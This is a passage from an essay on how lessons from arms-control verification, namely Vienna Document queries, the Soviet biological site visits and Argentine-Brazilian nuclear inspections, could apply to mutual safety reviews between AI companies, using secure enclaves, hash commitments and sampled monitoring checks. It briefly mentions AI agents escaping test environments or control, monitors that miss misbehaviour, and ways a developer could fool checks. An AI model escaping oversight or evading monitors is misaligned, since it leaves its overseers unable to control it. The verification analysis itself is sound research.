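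European governments strengthened the Stockholm rules in a series of Vienna Documents, beginning in 1990. The 2011 version required governments to give notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops and to invite observers to those involving at least 13,000. It also let any government ask another to explain, within 48 hours, unusual and significant troop movements away from normal bases. If the reply was unsatisfactory, the government that had asked could request a meeting with the other, and then one with all the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

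In February 2022 Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia used this procedure to ask Belarus about Union Resolve, its exercise with Russian troops. Belarus replied that the exercise was too small to report, according to Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022). Its diplomats came to a meeting on 14 February but said that attending did not mean they accepted the use of the procedure against Belarus, according to the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022).

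Ukraine sent its own request to Russia on 11 February. Russia had to state where its forces were operating, when they would finish, which units were involved and what weapons they had, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. Russia missed the 48-hour deadline. On 14 February it replied that it was not conducting any significant activity that required notice, and the next day it said it would not attend any meetings on the matter, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. The head of the Russian delegation in Vienna told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the troop movements were regular combat training.

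Forty-four countries attended the first meeting on Ukraine's request, but Russia did not. Russia also missed another meeting on 18 February, where Ukraine said that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops and more than 1,800 tanks near the border and in occupied Crimea. The figures are in the OSCE's record of the meeting, *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022). Canada's delegation complained that Russia routinely used the Vienna Document to inspect other countries while doing as little as possible in return. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

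Russia's refusal was a less clear warning than it may seem in hindsight. Russia had also failed to give Ukraine a detailed explanation when it massed troops on the eastern border in 2014, the year it seized Crimea and covertly sent forces into eastern Ukraine. But in April 2021 Russia gave almost the same answer as in 2022, and most of the troops then returned to their bases, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*.

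Suppose, using invented figures, that a neighbour thinks an attack and an exercise are equally likely, and that a government planning an attack would refuse to explain itself 90% of the time. If a government holding an exercise would refuse only 20% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of an attack from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If it would refuse 70% of the time, out of habit or pride, the probability rises only to about 56%. A refusal is most informative when innocent parties almost never refuse. If AI companies regularly turned down reviewers to protect trade secrets, it would be harder to recognise a company that refused because it was hiding something worse.

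A clearer warning alone would not have stopped the invasion. The Vienna Document was a political commitment with no penalty for breaking it, and Russia could decide for itself that its troops were doing nothing significant. Lithuania's delegation told the OSCE (2022) that the procedure could work only if the government being questioned took part properly. Sharp had seen the weakness in 1988, when she called the Stockholm rules "fair weather" measures that put tolerable limits on armies not planning aggression.

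Other governments could still use the warning to arm Ukraine or prepare sanctions, but the Vienna Document did not require them to. Similarly, among AI companies, if South refuses a review, North learns something about South, but South suffers no penalty unless a government, an insurer or a contract imposes one. North may also respond by abandoning its own restraint.

Hosts can also offer access as a political favour. In September 2025 two American soldiers observed a Russian-Belarusian exercise near Barysaw, north-east of Minsk. The Belarusian defence minister promised them the best seats and published a video of the encounter. The visit came as the United States was renewing contact with the Belarusian leader, according to *US soldiers as observers at Russian-Belarusian military drills* (2025). By contrast, American officers came to the same region in 1987 because the Soviet Union had no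 right to refuse them.

### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

For AI, governments have not agreed on anything comparable to the Stockholm inspections. The closest step between the two leading AI powers came in September 2026, when the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

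The channel resembles one that the United States and the Soviet Union created under an agreement signed on 15 September 1987. Each government set up a nuclear risk reduction centre in its capital, and the two centres used a link parallel to the leaders' hotline to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. The centres were meant to stop one side from mistaking a test for an attack, and they did not carry out inspections.

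An AI channel could prevent the same kind of mistake. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 broke into a Chinese bank, American officials could tell Beijing that nobody in their government had ordered it. Chinese officials might not believe them, but they would hear the explanation before deciding how to respond. The channel would only work if the other side answered, and the Chinese military refused a hotline call during the balloon crisis of 2023.

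An incident notice provides much less information than an inspection. The sending government chooses what to include, and the receiving government gains no right to visit a data centre, examine a model or question a company's safety staff. If no notice arrives, there may have been no incident, or a company may have hidden one from its own government. In 1987 each superpower could check many launch notices against its own satellites and radars, but neither the United States nor China can reliably detect a model escaping control inside the other's data centres. Governments also use the channel only after something has gone wrong, whereas a developer deciding whether to slow down needs to know beforehand how careful its foreign rivals are being.

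## Mutual visits to biological and nuclear sites

Inspectors at a biological or nuclear site have a harder job than an officer counting tanks near Minsk in 1987, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Safety work and capability work at an AI company are also hard to tell apart. Around 1990, two groups of rivals let each other into such sites. American, British and Soviet (later Russian) experts visited biological laboratories from 1991 to 1994, and the visits left the West more suspicious than before. Argentina and Brazil began with presidential tours of secret uranium plants in 1987, and they still inspect each other's nuclear sites.

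### The Soviet laboratories in January 1991

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and kept building a huge weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the work. The American and British governments protested privately, and after long negotiations the Soviet government let a joint team into four institutes in January 1991.

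David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on every visit, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) that haggling over the size of the team, the length of the visits and even vaccinations gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The host was Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, who moved to the United States the following year. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes a bus driver with orders not to hurry, long welcoming lectures, and large lunches with plenty of vodka and cognac, all meant to leave less time for inspection.

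At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the institute's director warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend two weeks in quarantine. The visitors didn't know that Alibek had already ordered staff to disinfect the whole site, so they could have entered safely without protective clothing. They never saw the plague laboratories. When the British team leader, Chris Davis, asked to see a room built for testing explosives, his guide said first that he had lost the key and then that the light bulb had gone. Davis took out a flashlight, and the guide tried to grab it. The walls were dented, which the guide blamed on workmen's hammers. He had forgotten the official story, which was that the staff set off explosions to study defences against germ attacks.

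At Koltsovo in Siberia, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. When the visitors asked to take samples, Alibek said he had no instructions and that permission might take a while, and the visitors let the matter drop. In Leningrad they noticed a powerful milling machine that had been too heavy for the staff to remove, and their hosts told them it was for grinding salt.

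Two weeks later, Biopreparat reported a victory of sorts to its superiors, because the visitors could prove nothing. But the visitors could compare each excuse with Pasechnik's detailed description, and they left with even deeper suspicions of a massive weapons programme, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010).

Hoffman's documents also show that Soviet officials deceived one another. In May 1990 the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme. That same month, by Alibek's account, Gorbachev's office issued a decree that Alibek had drafted to end Biopreparat's weapons work. A colleague had apparently added a paragraph requiring the agency to keep its plants ready for production, and Alibek closed production lines while others kept building. The head of an AI company could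 also sincerely give a rival a false assurance if managers had told him only what he wanted to hear.

A visit to a site with both civilian and military uses can also make an innocent host look guilty. Suppose, with invented figures, that visitors think a laboratory is equally likely to be civilian or military. They then find an aerosol test chamber, and 90% of military laboratories of this type have one, compared with 60% of civilian ones. The visitors' estimate that the laboratory is military should rise from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, even if the host uses the chamber only for vaccine research. The host can remove this added suspicion only with an explanation the visitors can check.

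### The Soviet visit to the United States

Gorbachev had asked for nothing in return for his original invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected visits of their own. In December 1991 a Soviet team of 13 toured four American sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the United States had worked on germ weapons before President Nixon ended the programme in 1969.

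Soviet military intelligence had briefed the team with satellite photographs, including one of a round building at Fort Detrick that looked like a test chamber. The Americans seemed not to know which building the team meant, which made the visitors more suspicious. There they found a heap of greyish powder, which their escorts said was salt for icy roads. A Soviet colonel tasted it and confirmed that it was salt. Alibek's staff in Leningrad had given much the same explanation, but this time a visitor could test it on the spot.

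The military members of the team kept searching. One climbed onto a laboratory bench and began removing ceiling tiles. The Americans tried not to laugh when another stopped the bus at Pine Bluff and climbed a water tower.

Alibek arrived half-convinced that the Americans were hiding something. Their friendly, ready answers didn't reassure him, because he had rehearsed his own staff to give good answers too. The Americans had also rehearsed, with Fort Detrick's deputy commander dividing his managers into two groups, one playing sceptical Soviet visitors and the other answering their questions. Alibek changed his mind because of evidence that would have been hard to stage. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet programme had two thousand. Doors at the test site in Utah were rusty, and the waste tanks at Pine Bluff stood in a dusty building where he picked up a notebook last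 used in 1973. By the time he saw scientists in a former weapons plant nearby grafting bird skin onto mice to study transplant rejection, he had concluded that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme.

Alibek's superiors in Moscow drew a different conclusion. Before the team left, Biopreparat's chief, General Yuri Kalinin, had told one member to come back with evidence of American weapons. According to Alibek and Handelman, Kalinin and that member claimed, in a summary they attached to the team's ten-page report, that the visit had proved an American weapons programme existed. The report reached the Kremlin with a recommendation from the military that Russia continue its own offensive research, and Alibek resigned.

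Alibek had reasons to present himself well, and the two participants disagree about who chose the four Soviet institutes. Kelly says the West did, because Pasechnik knew them, while Alibek says his agency did. But Kelly confirms the deception in Russia. He also records that the Soviet side accused the United States of keeping a mothballed weapons capability. The Soviet visitors had seen derelict bunkers and filling lines, which gave the charge some basis, though Kelly regards it as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations.

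An honest host and a convinced inspector were therefore not enough, because the findings had to pass through an official whose organisation depended on having an enemy. An AI company's reviewers could face the same problem if their report went first to an executive whose budget depended on the race. The Stockholm rules gave some protection by requiring inspectors to send their report to every member government. The American and British teams, by contrast, reported only to their own governments, and the three countries never wrote a joint assessment.

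### The agreement of 1992 and the drug companies

Russian President Boris Yeltsin banned offensive biological research in April 1992. That September, American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow and agreed on a more formal process. Under the text in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), visitors could go to any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, with "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping". They would respect commercial secrets, and after the first visits Russia could visit American and British sites on comparable terms. The officials left visits to military sites to a working group.

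The Americans saw Russian return visits as a reward for Russia once it had cleared itself of suspicion, while the Russians wanted equal treatment. An American official quoted in *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) said that the United States would accept return visits only if its own first visits to Russia went well.

The first test, in November 1992, was discouraging. A commission of Russian academics investigated Pasechnik's old institute with Western experts as observers, but the observers ended up asking the questions while the academics watched. The commission then concluded that nothing improper was going on.

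The terms also became less generous. By May 1993 the three governments had agreed to limit sampling and recording and to allow managed access, under which the host may shield sensitive details as long as the inspector can still answer the question at hand. Western teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. Two of the sites shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also suspected. The Russians defined a site by its legal boundary and offered to open the other organisations' buildings only if the visitors gave up a visit elsewhere. Even so, at three of the four sites the teams found signs of past weapons work, such as production halls built to withstand attack and space for weapon-filling lines.

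Managed access can reassure inspectors only if the host cooperates in other ways. When a host has already lied, inspectors will assume that whatever it keeps from view is incriminating. Kelly writes that "abuse of managed access can create additional suspicion and concern".

Russian teams made their return visits in February and March 1994. They chose two plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer, a government animal disease centre on Plum Island and a British company, Evans Medical. One Pfizer site, in Indiana, had housed a wartime factory for anthrax weapons, and the Russians found the factory in ruins. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in.

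Kelly thinks the visits probably did not harm Pfizer commercially, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. Its opposition was one reason the United States in 2001 rejected a draft agreement that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Evans Medical had a much easier time. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, when it had in fact packaged a vaccine for British soldiers. Government advisers helped the company prepare, and it handled the requests for access comfortably. An AI company that had practised a review, with advice on what it could safely show, would probably also be less likely to panic.

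### Why the visits stopped

The three governments next tried to agree on rules for visiting military sites. In April 1994 the Americans and British gave Russia a confidential account of their own past weapons programmes, but Russia gave nothing in return until that autumn, when its presentation fell far short of what they expected. The proposed rules would have limited each visit to two days and kept visitors out of parts of a site. By 1995 the parties were also disputing old weapons sites and access to sites in other countries. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart, who never replied.

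Hansard (1999) gives the final count of visits under the 1992 agreement as four to Russia and four to the West, with three to the United States and one to Britain. The earlier round was also equal, with four Soviet institutes and four American sites. Equal numbers of visits covered a smaller share of Russia's suspicious sites, because Russia had many more of them. Suppose South has ten suspicious laboratories and North has two. After two visits each way, South's inspectors have seen both of North's laboratories, and North's inspectors have seen two of South's ten. To get a third visit, North has to offer a site that nobody has reason to suspect, which may belong to a company like Pfizer.

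Kelly considers the demand for reciprocity the first step in the loss of Western confidence, because it drew attention away from Russia and let Moscow make accusations of its own. He adds that it also kept the process going and probably helped Soviet leaders persuade the directors of secret institutes to let foreigners in. AI companies would start in a better position, since neither would be accusing the other of breaking a treaty. But if Anthropic found an OpenAI model worrying and asked to look further into it, OpenAI could ask for the same access to Anthropic's best unreleased model, and Anthropic might drop its request. The companies could prevent this by agreeing beforehand that routine visits must be reciprocal, but that a specific, documented concern entitles a company to a follow-up visit without having to grant one in return.

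David Franz, an American army scientist who took part in the talks, blames the confrontational approach. In an interview for the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), he describes an October 1994 session in Moscow where diplomats argued over how many laboratories each side could visit and what it could cover up. The lead American negotiator sent Franz and a Russian colonel to another room with a disputed passage that was "only science", and they settled it in about 20 minutes. Franz thinks that sending more scientists to work on a common problem, instead of trying to force an admission, would have served both sides better.

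Safety researchers from rival AI companies might get along equally well. But scientists also ran the Soviet deception, and at Koltsovo superiors contradicted the technicians who told the truth. Experts who get along can quickly agree on how to take a sample, but they usually need someone else's permission to take it.

The visits were more successful at gathering evidence. They confirmed what Pasechnik had reported, and Kelly believes the process encouraged Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. The visits also led to the dismantling of some equipment at Obolensk, although Russia's economic collapse may explain much of the conversion to civilian work. The military laboratories stayed closed to the visitors. In the 2020s the State Department still found that Russia had failed to comply with its biological weapons commitments, according to the Arms Control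 Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

Even the detective work depended heavily on defectors. Without Pasechnik, the visitors might not have known which institutes to ask for or why a salt mill mattered. OpenAI's restrictions on conversations between its employees and embedded evaluators matter so much partly because evaluators who can't hear from insiders may not know what to ask to see.

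### Argentina and Brazil open their secret plants

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were under military rule and had ambitious nuclear programmes, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each worried that the other might build a bomb. Relations improved after they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979, and the next year they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation.

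In November 1983 Argentina revealed that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a secret plant in Patagonia. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. The same equipment can in principle produce both. Argentina told Brazil's president before it told the public. Brazil gave Argentina the same advance notice before announcing its own success with enrichment in September 1987.

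By then both countries had civilian presidents. Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina took his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. In April 1988 Alfonsín visited Aramar, the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre in São Paulo state. That November Sarney toured a laboratory for extracting plutonium from used fuel, located at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires.

The visits deprived the military programmes of their secrecy and showed each country's officers that their own president was prepared to reveal what they had been doing. They also made it easier for technicians from the two countries to visit each other's sites. A president on a guided tour can't verify anything, though, and a determined cheat could have hidden a second plant. In 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the air force had dug in the Amazon region, apparently for a nuclear test.

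On 18 July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It also banned nuclear explosions for civil projects such as digging canals, because nobody could distinguish the devices from bombs. The agreement created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check compliance. That December the two countries and ABACC signed a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites worldwide. ABACC (2016) lists both agreements among the most important in its history.

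The political decision came before the inspections, as it did in Europe. Both governments were short of money, wanted closer trade and wanted more control over their armed forces, and neither faced an enemy that a bomb would have helped it resist. Each side learned from the visits which enrichment method the other had chosen and how far it had got, which revealed something about their relative position. Neither responded by racing ahead, which fits the formal models of races with low enmity.

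### How ABACC inspects

Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check sites in each other's countries. Most of them work for their own country's nuclear organisations and join ABACC's missions when its secretariat calls on them. The secretariat has staff from both countries and answers to a commission with two members from each.

Each operator first records all the nuclear material it holds, receives and ships, and its national authority passes these accounts to ABACC as a declaration. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what is on the site. They count and weigh containers, measure the uranium's enrichment, collect samples for a laboratory, and check the seals and cameras that monitor material between visits. IAEA inspectors often work alongside them but reach their own conclusions.

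The main calculation is a material balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and has 519 kg left, 1 kg is missing. Some difference is normal because scales are imperfect and a little material sticks to pipes. If the expected measurement error is 2 kg, a 1 kg difference would not worry inspectors, but they would want an explanation for 10 kg. ABACC raises discrepancies with the country concerned. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other can suspend or end it.

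ABACC gives these figures for 2025:

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Facilities under safeguards** | 75 |
| **Inspections** | 119 |
| **Inspectors** | 98 |
| **Surveillance cameras installed** | 45 |
| **Samples collected** | 45 |
| **Nuclear material, in significant quantities** | 4,780 |

A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses, and is 8 kg for plutonium. The total does not mean that the two countries could quickly build 4,780 bombs, because much of the material would need much more processing. Inspections average about 1.6 per facility, though the agency visits some sites much more often than others.

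After 35 years, much of ABACC's work is routine. ABACC (2025) describes a four-day course in which 12 Brazilian inspectors studied the surveillance systems used at Argentine plants, including a laser curtain. Ten new Argentine inspectors took a general course in Buenos Aires in October 2026, and the following week ABACC hosted officials from both governments and the IAEA for the 24th meeting of their liaison committee. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) also records many coordination meetings with the two national authorities and the IAEA. The biological visits had no comparable routine, and their one working group met only twice.

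### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over managed access to a plant at Resende, where Brazil was preparing to enrich uranium on a larger scale using centrifuges its navy had designed. These machines spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Brazil said the design was a valuable trade secret and put panels around the machines, but the IAEA wanted a better view. Some foreign critics suspected that Brazil was hiding illegally acquired technology, or that it might one day use the plant for weapons.

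The two sides reached a compromise late that year. The centrifuges stayed behind panels, but inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections that led to and from them. They could also measure everything that went in and came out.

To see why this can work, suppose the operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.711% is uranium-235. The plant enriches part of it to 4% and leaves the rest at 0.25%. Both the total weight and the weight of uranium-235 have to balance, so the enriched product must weigh

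1,000 × (0.711 − 0.25) / (4 − 0.25) ≈ 123 kg,

and the remainder 877 kg. If inspectors find only 113 kg of product, they know that 10 kg has gone somewhere else, without knowing anything about how the centrifuges spin.

This calculation would not catch an operator who secretly fed in extra uranium and removed the extra product, because the declared material would still balance. The operator would need undeclared containers and somewhere to connect them, so the inspectors needed to see the pipes. Surprise visits make this harder to hide, and laboratories can often detect traces of highly enriched uranium in dust wiped from surfaces. The inspectors were checking what Brazil did with the plant, but the panels still concealed how efficient the machines were, so they could be less sure how much it could produce if Brazil ever broke its promise.

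Brazil could cover the machines because the inspectors were tracking uranium, which they could monitor as it entered and left the plant. Biological inspectors could not rely on this method because microbes multiply. A country can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, so measuring what enters and leaves a laboratory reveals very little about what the laboratory is for.

### What an AI developer could offer inspectors

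The table compares the conditions in the two programmes with those at the leading AI companies.

| | Biological visits | Argentina and Brazil | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political will** | Officials in Moscow kept hiding the programme | Both presidents wanted to end the rivalry | Several leaders favour pacing but still race |
| **Something to count** | Very little | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips and computing time, but not safety itself |
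| **Disclosure before inspection** | Late and incomplete from Russia | Secret plants revealed, then full accounts | Some test results, with important evidence redacted |
| **Standing joint body** | None | ABACC | None |
| **Outside safeguards** | None | The IAEA | Outside auditors due by the end of the year |

AI developers probably have more political will for mutual visits than the Soviet Union had, but less than Argentina and Brazil had. Their leaders have publicly asked for pacing, whereas no Soviet official publicly asked for biological inspections. But an AI company may expect enormous profits from being first, while Argentina and Brazil had little to gain from being the first to build a bomb.

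Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment with instruments, but AI safety work has no comparable standard measure. Reviewers can count hours of testing or the share of computing power spent on monitoring, but these figures don't show how good the work is. Two safety tests with the same name may differ greatly in quality, and a company can spend 20% of its computing power on monitors that miss most misbehaviour. When assessing quality, inspectors would be closer to Kelly's position in Obolensk, judging whether an explanation made sense.

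A promise to pause training is easier to measure because inspectors can count chip-hours. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it declares 6.9 million hours of approved work and 200,000 hours of idle time, then 100,000 hours are missing, and inspectors can ask how they were used. But computing leaves no physical material to measure afterwards, and a company could list a forbidden training run as approved work, so inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips did. Some of the cryptographic and hardware methods under development are meant to provide these records without revealing the model itself.

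The companies also lack an organisation that would outlast a bad visit. Embedded pilots of a few weeks or months are closer to the biological visits than to ABACC, although METR's position inside both OpenAI and Anthropic is a possible start. Copying ABACC's use of inspectors from the rival side would be risky, because an Anthropic researcher who spent a month inspecting OpenAI would return to work on competing models knowing what she had seen. AI would be better suited to a joint agency with permanent staff and a waiting period before they could work for a developer.

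Companies could adopt ABACC's practice of declaring first and inspecting afterwards, and they wouldn't have to wait for an agency to do so. Before a review, each company would give the reviewers a confidential list of its most capable models, its large training runs and its serious safety incidents. The biological inspectors never had a full declaration to check, so they had to prove that a laboratory's purpose was military. AI reviewers would have a simpler job, because an undeclared model running on the company's servers would show that the list was false, even if no one could agree on how dangerous the model was.

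## Checking safety without exposing capability

A confidential list of a company's best models and largest training runs would help reviewers catch a lie, but a rival that saw the list would know almost exactly how far ahead or behind the company was. Arms controllers have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads, whose designs are secret. In 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials a machine that could confirm a weapon component contained weapons-grade plutonium without revealing how the weapon was built. Engineers are now building rough equivalents for AI. So far, these are much better for checking whether a company followed a procedure than for determining whether the procedure made its models safe.

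### What each kind of evidence gives away

| Evidence | What it shows about safety | What it gives away about capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Test results** | How a model behaved on particular tests | A lot if the tests measure dangerous abilities such as hacking, but much less if they measure refusals |
| **Incident records** | What went wrong and how quickly staff responded | What the company's AI agents can do and what work it gives them |
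| **Monitoring coverage** | How much model activity the company watches, but not how much misbehaviour it misses | Little as a percentage, but the raw counts show how much AI labour the company uses |
| **Training data** | Whether the company removed dangerous material or trained on its own safety tests | Data sources and training tasks that a rival could copy |
| **Computing use** | Whether the company really paused a training run | The likely size and timing of its next model |
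| **Internal models** | How the company's most advanced systems behave | Nearly everything about its relative position |

The form of the evidence matters as well as the kind. If South says that it monitors 98% of its agents' work sessions, North learns something about South's caution and almost nothing about its strength. Giving the same rate as 4.9 million of 5 million sessions would also tell North how far South has automated its research.

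Safety information is harder to separate from capability information in incident records, because a report that an agent escaped its test environment through an unknown software flaw also shows that the agent can find such flaws. The computing records needed to check a promised pause have the same problem.

### A machine that answers yes or no

Nuclear scientists address this problem with an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that takes a secret measurement and displays only an agreed answer. *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, by Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, explains that the barrier must keep the host's secrets from the inspectors while assuring them that the answer comes from genuine, accurate data.

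On 16 August 2000, a Russian delegation watched a machine examine a plutonium pit, the core of a nuclear weapon, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the machine checked six properties, including the plutonium's mass, age and symmetry, without releasing classified information. For mass, it checked only whether the pit contained at least 500 grams of plutonium. The United States had already disclosed that all its pits contained at least that much, so the Russians learned nothing new about the design from a pass.

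In *Warhead Confirmation* (MacArthur, 2014), a Los Alamos scientist asks why inspectors should believe the red and green lights when the object, the equipment and the data are all hidden. At Los Alamos, the scientists first measured two unclassified plutonium samples in the open. After the scientists had measured the pit, the Russians picked one of the samples to be measured again with the barrier in place. MacArthur also suggests designing the equipment jointly and letting inspectors take away randomly selected parts to examine in private.

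Even a perfectly built barrier can leak. If *X* is the secret and *Y* is the displayed answer, an ideal barrier satisfies

P(*X* | *Y*) = P(*X*),

so that seeing the answer doesn't change what the inspector believes about the secret. But the answer has to say something about whether the item is genuine, and that may be related to the secret. In an example from Reinhardt and colleagues, a genuine item contains caesium and one of two other radioactive ingredients, and the host wants to hide which. Identifying the ingredient takes one bit of information. In the worst case, with one setting of the device, a single "valid" or "invalid" reveals nearly 0.8 bits. An inspector who already knew that the container held either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium would learn the ingredient simply by learning that the item was genuine.

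### Tests in a sealed environment

The closest AI equivalent is a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the data centre's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the file.

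*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company and an evaluator can use an enclave to keep secrets from each other during a test. Both check the signed hash to confirm that the enclave is running the software they expect. The company then uploads its model, and the evaluator uploads its questions. Each reviews and approves the other's code. A party can hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The enclave then runs the test and releases the agreed result.

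The same method solves a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Two AI companies could use it to learn which is ahead without revealing their scores. They could also avoid learning this by refusing to approve any program that makes the comparison.

Google DeepMind announced a trial of the method in August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind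 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British safety institute used only public material.

The trial still required considerable trust in Google. Some of the model's code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI accepted these conditions, but OpenAI might not if it were testing a Google model during a race. AVERI's staff also read the model's answers, from which a competitor would learn a good deal about the model's abilities. To avoid this, rivals would need to agree on an automatic scoring program and release only its final result.

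Computing overhead looks like a smaller obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (2025) described a slow prototype that ran on ordinary processors and estimated that a version on suitable AI chips might have an overhead of about five times. Trask and colleagues put their system's overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort. However, their trial used a single chip, and the largest models would need many enclaves working together.

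A company could also cheat by submitting a less dangerous model than the one it uses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest checking that the code and weights in the test match those used in training or deployment. Comparing hashes can do this without revealing the weights, if someone can also verify what the company is running outside the test.

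### Committing to records before anyone checks them

Hashes can also keep a company from secretly rewriting its records. If South gives North a hash of today's safety log, North can't read the log from the hash, but any later change to the log would produce a different hash. *Training Witnesses* (2026) extends this idea to training through commitments to the data and the state of the model at every step.

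*SciCheck* (2026) adds a spot check. A developer divides a training run into segments and commits to the data used in each segment and the model's state at its start and end. After the developer commits, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will repeat. If the verifier starts from the recorded state, uses the recorded data and gets an end state quite different from the recorded one, the developer did not do the work it declared.

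Even when a developer has reported its training honestly, repeating the work won't give exactly the same result. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that gives 0 on one type of NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another, and such differences can accumulate over a long run. *SciCheck* therefore measures the mismatch relative to how much the model's weights changed during the segment. The verifier also needs the model and data to repeat the work, so rivals would have to do it in a data centre that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

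Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually remove the need to repeat a calculation to check it, because they let a company prove that the result is correct without revealing its secret inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model with hidden weights achieves a stated value on an agreed text. But the auditor still sees the model's architecture and the value, which could be its loss. The proof would therefore protect the weights but reveal the same kind of figure that OpenAI has proposed as a measure of progress. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates related proofs for a model's everyday outputs as still requiring research, because for frontier models they cost orders of magnitude more than companies could afford.

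### One procedure, one answer

Commitments and enclaves together could let North learn whether South followed an agreed procedure, and nothing else. In this invented example, the companies agree that a monitor will check every session in which an AI agent works on South's own code, and that a person will review within a day anything the monitor flags.

1. Each evening, South sends North a hash of that day's session records, built so that South can later prove that any single record was included.
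2. At the end of the month, each company contributes a random number. The combination selects 300 of the month's 200,000 sessions, and neither company could have predicted which.
3. South loads those 300 records into an enclave. A program that both companies have approved checks that the records match the hashes and that the monitoring and any necessary review took place.
4. The program outputs "yes" if all 300 pass and "no" otherwise. North sees nothing else.

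If South skipped the procedure in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance that *k* random draws catch it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 300 draws, North would catch South about 95% of the time if South skipped 1% of sessions, but only 26% of the time if South skipped 0.1%. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that catching a rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence takes 3,200 draws. Under a rule that allows no failures, a careful South that accidentally missed 0.1% of its reviews would also get a "no" 26% of the time, so the companies might prefer a larger sample and a rule that tolerates a few failures.

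The size of the log shows how much South uses agents. To hide this, South could pad the log to a million entries with recognisable blanks. Four out of five draws would then be blanks, so the program would need 1,500 draws to check about as many real sessions as before.

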